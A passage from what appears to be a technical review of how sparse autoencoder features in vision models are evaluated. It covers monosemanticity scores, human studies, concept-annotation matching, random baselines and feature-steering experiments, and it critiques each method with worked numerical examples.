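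The ReLU dictionaries also look odd. Their largest overlap was the same on all three image collections, at 0.2111 for ViT and SigLIP and 0.3146 for DINOv2, and these values are close to what random directions would give. Either training barely moved the directions from where they started, or the calculation used an untrained dictionary by mistake. If training barely moved them, a nearly random dictionary can reach an autointerpretability score of 0.35.

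### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures, including variance explained, sparsity and the two scores above, across all 27 combinations. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and none of those three pairs included the Monosemanticity Score or the autointerpretability score. The team concludes that no single measure can show whether a vision autoencoder is interpretable.

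The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is unfair to the Monosemanticity Score. Chiaburu and colleagues used the preprint's formula, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of by their total weight, so a feature's score depends heavily on how often it is active. A feature that is fully active on 1% of images, all with a similarity of 0.9, gets 0.9 from the final formula but only 0.00009 from the preprint's. A feature that is active at about half strength on nearly every image, with an average similarity of 0.1, gets 0.025 from the preprint's formula and so ranks far above the good feature.

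This explains much of the monosemanticity column, where the densest autoencoders do best and the sparsest do worst. It also means these values can't be compared with the much higher values Pach and colleagues report. Their preprint includes scores of 1.00, which its printed formula can't produce, so the formula was probably a misprint.

The reference encoder also differs between rows. Chiaburu and colleagues used SigLIP for the ViT features, ViT for the DINOv2 features and DINOv2 for the SigLIP features. The ViT rows have the highest monosemanticity for every type of autoencoder, but this may be due more to the SigLIP reference than to ViT.

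Even with these faults corrected, the two scores could disagree. For example, a stripe detector could have a low Monosemanticity Score but a label that predicts its activations very well.

### How well people understand features

Human judgment remains the standard for both scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest human test so far of features from vision autoencoders, collecting 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They trained TopK autoencoders with 38 active features on six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images.

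They first found a flaw in the older test, in which people choose which of two new photographs activates a unit more. When they replaced the top images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. Participants could also see the images that activate the unit least, so they could rule out a photograph without understanding the unit. The first model had scored 83% in the original test and the second 80%, but the second model's score is further above its new baseline.

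In the new test, participants study nine top images with heatmaps, along with a synthetic image that activates the feature. They then either click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond, or describe the feature in their own words. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the average. The click scores

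$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel that ranks above 90% of the others scores 0.75 if 80% of the pixels are below the average, but 0.9 if only half are. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance level, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the average. That gives 0.35 when the fraction is 80%. The score therefore somewhat penalizes features that respond to small areas.

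They used CLIP to measure how well each description fits the top images, and a text model to measure whether different people described a feature in the same way. The table gives the results, with click scores out of 100 and participants' confidence in their descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Vision model | Click score | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
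| ViT-S, trained on class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the least agreement, so a researcher's feeling that they understand a feature is poor evidence for its label. The ViT-B trained on class labels did better than the four newer models of the same size on all three measures of understanding. Features that responded to small, compact areas were easier to understand. A model's performance on ordinary tasks didn't predict how well people understood its features. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six models.

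Human tests can be inexpensive. The team recruited about 440 people at $2.95 each, or about $1,300 in total, for a study that covered roughly 6,000 features.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

Some image datasets label far more than the main object. CUB, a set of bird photographs, records 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO marks 80 kinds of objects in everyday scenes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses these annotations to test whether a dictionary contains the concepts people labelled.

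They treat each feature as simply on or off for an image. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is on. A single number combines the two:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally. With $\beta = 0.5$, precision counts for more.

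Feature splitting can spread an attribute over several features, so the method looks for a small group that covers it together. It works as follows:

1. Start with all the images that have the attribute. These are the uncovered images.
2. Find the feature with the highest $F_\beta$ on the uncovered images.
3. Add it to the group, and count the group as on wherever at least one of its features is on.
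4. If this doesn't raise the group's $F_1$ for the whole attribute, drop the feature and stop.
5. Remove the images on which the feature is on from the uncovered ones, and return to step 2 until the group has three features.

Suppose images 1 to 4 out of ten show a striped belly. Feature A is on for images 1 to 7, feature B for images 1 and 2, and feature C for images 3, 4 and 8. Feature A is the best single match by $F_1$, with a score of 0.73. With $\beta = 0.5$, the method picks B (0.83) over A (0.63) because B has no false positives. B misses images 3 and 4, so the method adds C. Together, B and C cover all four images with one false positive, for an $F_1$ of 0.89.

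The matching score is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to match an attribute by chance, and even untrained autoencoders score higher as they get wider. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same width.

Groups of features consistently matched attributes better than single features did. But all the autoencoders scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same image vectors, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that the features don't isolate. The annotations also limit the scores. Some bird photographs have the wrong labels, and a feature for lighting or for "Brazil" has no matching attribute, even though it may be perfectly clear.

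### Changing one thing in the picture

A feature can match an attribute without detecting it. Klotz and colleagues found a COCO feature that matched "sports ball", but its four top-activating images were all tennis scenes. Checking whether it detects balls or tennis scenes would require removing the ball from the images while keeping the court.

The team made such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes, one kind of object disappears. People checked every COCO pair but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. A later check suggests about 10% of the unflagged bird pairs contain faulty edits.

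For each pair, let $I_{add}$ be the group of features matched to the attribute that appears and $I_{rem}$ the group for the one that disappears. With $z_i$ as 1 or 0 for feature $i$ before the edit and $\hat{z}_i$ after it, the changes are

$$\delta_{add} = \max_{i \in I_{add}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{add}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{rem} = \max_{i \in I_{rem}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{rem}} z_i$$

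The perturbation score is the average of $\delta_{add}$ minus the average of $\delta_{rem}$. Suppose a plain breast becomes spotted in ten pairs. The "spotted" group switches on in six of them and off in one, giving an average of 0.5. The "plain" group switches off in four, giving −0.4. The score is 0.9, out of a maximum of 2. The COCO pairs only remove objects, so their maximum is 1.

Random switching in both directions cancels out in this score, so the score could hide instability. Klotz and colleagues checked for this using attributes that the edit should not have affected. The groups for those attributes still switched on or off 21% of the time for birds and 12% of the time for COCO scenes. 21% is a noticeable error rate for a test that changes one attribute, though the team considers these rates low. The on-off rule also does not measure changes in strength. If removing a ball cuts a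 feature's activation by 90% but leaves it above zero, the score would show no change.

Dictionary width affected the two scores differently. On COCO with CLIP, the matching score rose with width and levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 features. The perturbation score also rose up to that point, but then fell for most autoencoders. On the bird photographs, the two scores diverged most for TopK, whose matching score improved up to 2,048 features while its perturbation score peaked early and fell steeply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and its Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving on birds up to the largest size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, with 16 to 32 active features.

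This advice may not apply to the large dictionaries in other vision work. The widest dictionary here had 4,096 features, and all the autoencoders were trained on one vector per image, so the results are not direct evidence about patch features. The decline may also be partly due to a shortage of data. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, fewer than two per feature at the largest width. For two types of autoencoder, reconstruction error on new bird photographs rose as the dictionary grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

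### Untrained and random baselines

An interpretability score should at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a meaningless one. Klotz and colleagues tested this by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained TopK autoencoder and with random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero, but the average Monosemanticity Score hardly changed. Another measure, which compares each image's nearest neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

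An untrained autoencoder can do well on image similarity because CLIP already places similar images close together, so even a random direction in its space tends to pick out images that resemble each other. The score then reflects the quality of the vision model more than the quality of the dictionary. This is limited evidence against the Monosemanticity Score, because Pach and colleagues designed it for single features, while Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries. The bird collection is also a hard test, since any two of its images are fairly similar.

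Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use stricter baselines, in which part of the autoencoder still learns. Their main experiments trained autoencoders on language models, each with one of these restrictions:

- The feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- The feature directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
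- The encoder's weights are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and feature directions learn.

The autoencoders whose directions could move only slightly scored close to fully trained ones, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85% for full training. Automatic labels predicted whether a feature would be active on a passage of text with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90. Classifiers that used a single feature had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72, and a test of editing facts inside the model gave 0.73, compared with 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they don't claim that the features are meaningless.

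These directions are less random than the description suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Training can therefore move each direction a good part of the way towards something useful. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7.

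Fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one of the classifier tests, the same as the fully trained autoencoder. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will align with almost any concept by chance, as happened in the untrained autoencoders of Klotz and colleagues.

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. This test is more crowded than a typical vision dictionary, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions compared with eight in 768 for Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary. It still confirms that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts, whose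 absence a researcher is least likely to notice.

The same baselines would work for vision autoencoders and would require only a few extra training runs. They should have the same width and sparsity as the dictionary under study, because both affect the scores. If labels for the trained dictionary predict activations no better than labels for a dictionary with random directions, a high score is not evidence that training found the vision model's own concepts.

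## Testing features by changing them

If a feature's top images all show blue feathers, the feature is active when blue feathers are in the picture, but this correlation doesn't show whether the rest of the vision model uses the feature. A bird classifier could recognise blue jays by their crest and ignore the blue-feather feature, and the top images would look the same. Comparing two versions of an image that differ in one attribute can show what activates a feature. To find out how the feature affects the output, a researcher has to keep the picture the same and change the feature inside the model, which is called steering.

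### The steering operation

Stevens and colleagues steer a model in six steps:

1. Run the image up to the autoencoder's layer, encode each activation $a$ to get the feature strengths $z$, and decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat{a}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = a - \hat{a}$.
3. Set the chosen feature $k$ to a new strength $z'_k$, such as zero to suppress it or a high value to amplify it.
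4. Decode the changed strengths to get $\hat{a}'$.
5. Add the error back: $a' = \hat{a}' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $a'$ and compare its output with the output for $a$.

Without step 5, the output could change even if nobody edited a feature, because the model would receive an imperfect reconstruction. With step 5, everything except the edited feature cancels:

$$a' = a + (z'_k - z_k)\,D_k$$

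Steering moves the activation a chosen distance along one direction. A natural control is to move it the same distance along a random direction or an unrelated feature's direction.

Adding the error back can leave part of a suppressed concept in the activation. Suppose the activation is $(3, 0.5)$, the two feature directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the autoencoder gives strengths of 2.8 and 0.3. The error is $(0.2, 0.2)$. Setting the first feature to zero and adding the error back gives $(0.2, 0.5)$, so a little of the first concept remains. An L1 penalty shrinks strengths in this way, so suppressing a feature in a ReLU autoencoder can have the same result.

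### Suppressing feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues organise their tests as a cycle. They observe a prediction, form a hypothesis from the features active in the relevant part of the image, and intervene to test it. They compare this intervention to knockout experiments in genetics.

For classification, they trained a ReLU autoencoder on patch activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model, and a linear classifier on the final CLS token. The classifier identified 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. It classified the bird in one image as a blue jay. The researchers selected the patches on the wing, found a feature whose ImageNet examples suggested "blue feathers", and suppressed it. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They give three more similar examples.

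| Original prediction | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars but no red |

The newly predicted species fit the hypotheses well, since each lacks the trait that the researchers suppressed. But a classifier's second choice is often a similar bird, so any slight disturbance might produce some of these changes. Suppressing random features of similar strength would test this. Stevens and colleagues report no such control and no success rate, and they found the features by exploring images by hand.

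Another test used segmentation, with DINOv2 and a linear classifier that assigns each patch one of 151 labels. Suppressing a "sand" feature on every patch changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly affected the rest of the scene. Suppressing a "bed" feature changed the label of the pillows to "pillow" and that of the bedspread to "table". Suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van from the segmentation, which suggests that "car" is too narrow a label for the feature.

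They take the unchanged patches as evidence that features work independently of one another. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because setting a feature to zero has no effect on a patch where that feature is already zero. Patches without sand could change only through attention in the one remaining layer. Amplifying the feature everywhere would be a stricter test of independence.

Their comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 uses example images and no steering. Besides the "Brazil" feature, they found CLIP features for Germany and the United States. The German feature is active on the Brandenburg Gate but not on the Belgian flag, and the US feature is active on a portrait of George Washington but not on one of King Louis XIV of France. They take the German feature's selectivity as a sign that it captures cultural associations and not just visual similarity.

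Another CLIP feature was active on pictures of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature didn't respond reliably to these pictures, and its top ImageNet images had a different theme. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training on captions gave CLIP abstractions that DINOv2 lacks. The steering experiments don't test that conclusion, which depends on hand-picked images and one dictionary per model.

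### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues measured the effect of steering across thousands of features. They set one feature at a time to the same strength on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score adds up the squared changes over the words $v$ and averages them over $N$ images:

$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v \left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2$$

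Here $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering, and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ is the probability afterwards. If the original probabilities are small and steering divides nearly all the probability evenly among $n$ words, the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. A score of 1 means that one word receives all the probability, and the team's threshold of 0.10 corresponds to an even split among about ten words.

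The researchers tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in a layer 11 dictionary at a strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. Of these, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold, and about 100 moved almost all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable.

The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the promoted words belong together, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two synonyms. A low score is also ambiguous, since the vocabulary may lack the right word or the feature may need other features to be active with it.

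The team compared features with single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. In a 25% sample of each from layer 11, steering about 12,300 features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering 192 coordinates gave access to about 50. That is 11 times as many words from 64 times as many directions, so the features' advantage may come from the size of the dictionary. An equal number of random directions would be a fairer baseline.

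### Hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues then used steering to make CLIP ignore misleading cues. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrity photographs as male or female without relying on blond hair. In Waterbirds, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds without relying on the background. For each layer, they found the features whose average activation was higher by more than a set threshold when the cue was present, and set those features to zero. They chose the threshold using validation images.

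The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and cue that CLIP classifies least accurately. The strict rule requires a cut-off that improves both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule allows a drop of up to 4% in the other groups. Each entry is the best result from any layer.

| Task and rule | Unmodified CLIP | Selected features removed | Selected coordinates removed | Random features removed |
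|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 86.7% (layer 9) | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 36.6% (layer 5) | 22.4% | 22.6% |

The controls make these results stronger evidence than individual examples, but the strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are all multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably has 180 photographs. The strict gain, from 77.8% to 81.1%, would then be six photographs, and the relaxed gain would be 16. On Waterbirds, even the best result is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

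Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to isolate in earlier layers and local details, such as hair, in later ones. The order is the same under both rules, but the best layer depends on the rule, and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

The comparison omits a simpler method. The team used labels for hair colour and background to select the features. They could have used the same labels to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes one weighted sum of the raw activations, and then removed the direction it found. Without that test, it is unclear how much the autoencoder contributes.

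The third task was to resist typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "tiger" on a photograph makes CLIP classify it as a tiger. The team selected features in the last layer that became more active when text was added, and features with similar directions. Suppressing these 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The team compared the method with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input.

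| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Feature suppression alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. The two work well together, probably because feature suppression changes the image encoder while Defense-Prefix changes the text input.

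### Steering what a model writes or draws

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues steer the text that LLaVA writes about an image. LLaVA passes an image through CLIP's vision encoder, converts the tokens with a projector and gives them to a language model. They insert an autoencoder after layer 22 of CLIP, set one feature to a fixed value on every image token, and pass the decoded tokens on. They report that this can insert a concept into LLaVA's answer or suppress one without changing the prompt or the language model.

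The formula doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so LLaVA receives altered tokens even when no feature has changed. Its answer after an edit should therefore be compared with its answer to the unedited reconstruction. Setting the feature on every token also spreads a concept across the whole image when it might normally occupy only one corner. Suppression is less artificial because a sparse feature is already zero on most tokens.

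Olson and colleagues steered the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 through its text encoder. They trained their autoencoder on the tokens of written prompts, so its features are not visual features like those in the other experiments. They amplified one feature at a time and used a vision-language model to describe how the new images differed from the originals. The descriptions included "elderly", "sunglasses" and "anime".

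To check these labels, they used CLIP to compare images with prompts. Steered images had an average similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the label added, a statistically clear difference over 100 pairs of prompts and labels. But unsteered images had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt, so steering lowered the similarity by 0.048, four times the 0.012 gained by adding the label. The team doesn't report how similar the unsteered images are to the longer prompt, which would show whether adding the label raises similarity even without steering.

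### Linear probes on features and raw activations

Olson and colleagues also tested whether autoencoder features help a classifier with unfamiliar kinds of images. They trained linear probes on ImageNet, using either a model's raw image vectors or the feature strengths, and tested them on four other collections with ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy with raw vectors, then with features.

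| Model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0% → 75.5% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 70.2% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 68.6% → 66.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

The features did better than raw vectors in only five of the 12 comparisons, and averaged over the four collections, they did worse for all three models. Olson and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as a striking improvement. They say that more tuning might have improved the probes on raw vectors. The results show that the features keep much of the information a classifier needs, but they give little reason to prefer features when accuracy is the only goal.

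### Turning a steered activation back into a picture

A changed prediction shows that a feature matters, but not what it represents. Gu and colleagues address this by converting steered activations back into images. They use a decoder trained to generate pictures from the patch activations of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. For a patch feature, they multiply its strength by $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 4:

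$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k D_k$$

The researchers change only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's total activation in the image, and always at least four patches. They then run the model's last layer and decode the result. In one example, a feature's top-activating images suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it might also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Amplifying the feature turned the tail whiter, which supports the colour interpretation.

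To test whether such pictures help, the team selected 1,000 features for each combination of model and dataset, and five pairs of photographs for each feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra was given evidence about the feature and asked which photograph in each pair activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

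| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top images and steered pictures | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and least-activating images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

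Adding steered pictures to the top-activating and least-activating images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, including those for a second bird collection and for cars. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet. Steered pictures added at most 1.8 points, while adding the least-activating images to the top images added up to 6.9 points in the combinations shown. The least-activating images are also much easier to obtain than steered pictures, so they are the better first addition to a grid of top images.

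To check whether steering had worked, the team also encoded each generated picture again and measured whether the feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in 87.0% of cases for CLS features, but in only 64.4% for patch features, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Failures could come from the image decoder as well as from the feature, so the lower figure doesn't mean that a third of the patch features are meaningless.

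### When a strong activation has little effect

The image decoder can't read the CLS token, so Gu and colleagues steer a CLS feature through the patch features that influence it. They calculate the gradient $g_p$ of the CLS feature's activation at each patch $p$ and give every patch feature the score

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p |z_{pk}\,(g_p \cdot D_k)|$$

The first factor is how active the patch feature is. The second is its sensitivity, which estimates how much the CLS feature would change if the patch feature became slightly stronger. The two can differ widely. For one CLS feature, the patch feature with the second-highest score had an average activation of 239 but ranked only 146th by sensitivity. The one with the third-highest score had an average activation of 59 and ranked 20th by sensitivity.

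A CLS feature can also be highly sensitive to patch features that don't explain its activation in a given image. Of the 128 patch features this method found the CLS feature most sensitive to, 96% were inactive on the relevant patches. They could have changed the CLS feature if they had been active.

Steering the highest-scoring patch features changed the CLS feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active ones. The edits to the high-scoring features were larger, but their effect was still much greater relative to edit size (1.94% against 0.20%). In the examples Gu and colleagues show, the highest-scoring patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature, which is more active on the background than on the object.

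A simpler method is to move the patches directly along the gradient, without an autoencoder. At a small edit size, this raised the CLS feature by 181 inside the model, compared with 51 for a combination of 256 patch features. After the round trip through an image, the increases were 29 for the gradient and 13 for the patch features. With an edit three times as large, the gradient raised the feature by 343 inside the model but lowered it by 18.5 after the round trip, while the patch features raised it by 100 and 34. A strong edit along the gradient produces an activation that doesn't correspond to a sensible picture. Another baseline, the average difference between images with high and low activation, had almost no effect.

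### Unnatural values and shared evidence

As the gradient result illustrates, a large steering edit can put the model in a state that no photograph would produce, and its response is then weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150 on every patch, which may have caused this problem, and they acknowledge that it could explain some of the diffuse effects. Gu and colleagues found that strong amplification increasingly changed features other than the target. It is safer to test several strengths, starting within the range the feature reaches on real images.

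Suppressing a feature avoids extreme values, but it can fail to reveal the feature's role when other features carry the same information. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a convolutional network that identifies 70 families of aircraft. Sharma chose eight autoencoder features whose top patches showed recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted family in 22.0% of images, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Setting the feature itself to zero across the whole image changed none of the predictions.

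Suppressing the features lowered the correct family's score slightly, by 0.098 on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. Blurring lowered it by 4.5. Later layers can't have compensated for the suppression, because only an averaging step and the classifier follow the layer that Sharma edited. A more likely explanation for the difference is that blurring removes everything in the area, including other features that indicate the same aircraft.

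When a feature is suppressed in an earlier layer, attention could also bring back the missing information from other patches. So if suppression has little effect, that doesn't show that the model ignores the concept. Suppressing related features together is a better test, especially when absorption or splitting has spread a concept over several of them. A random group of features of the same size and strength can serve as the control.
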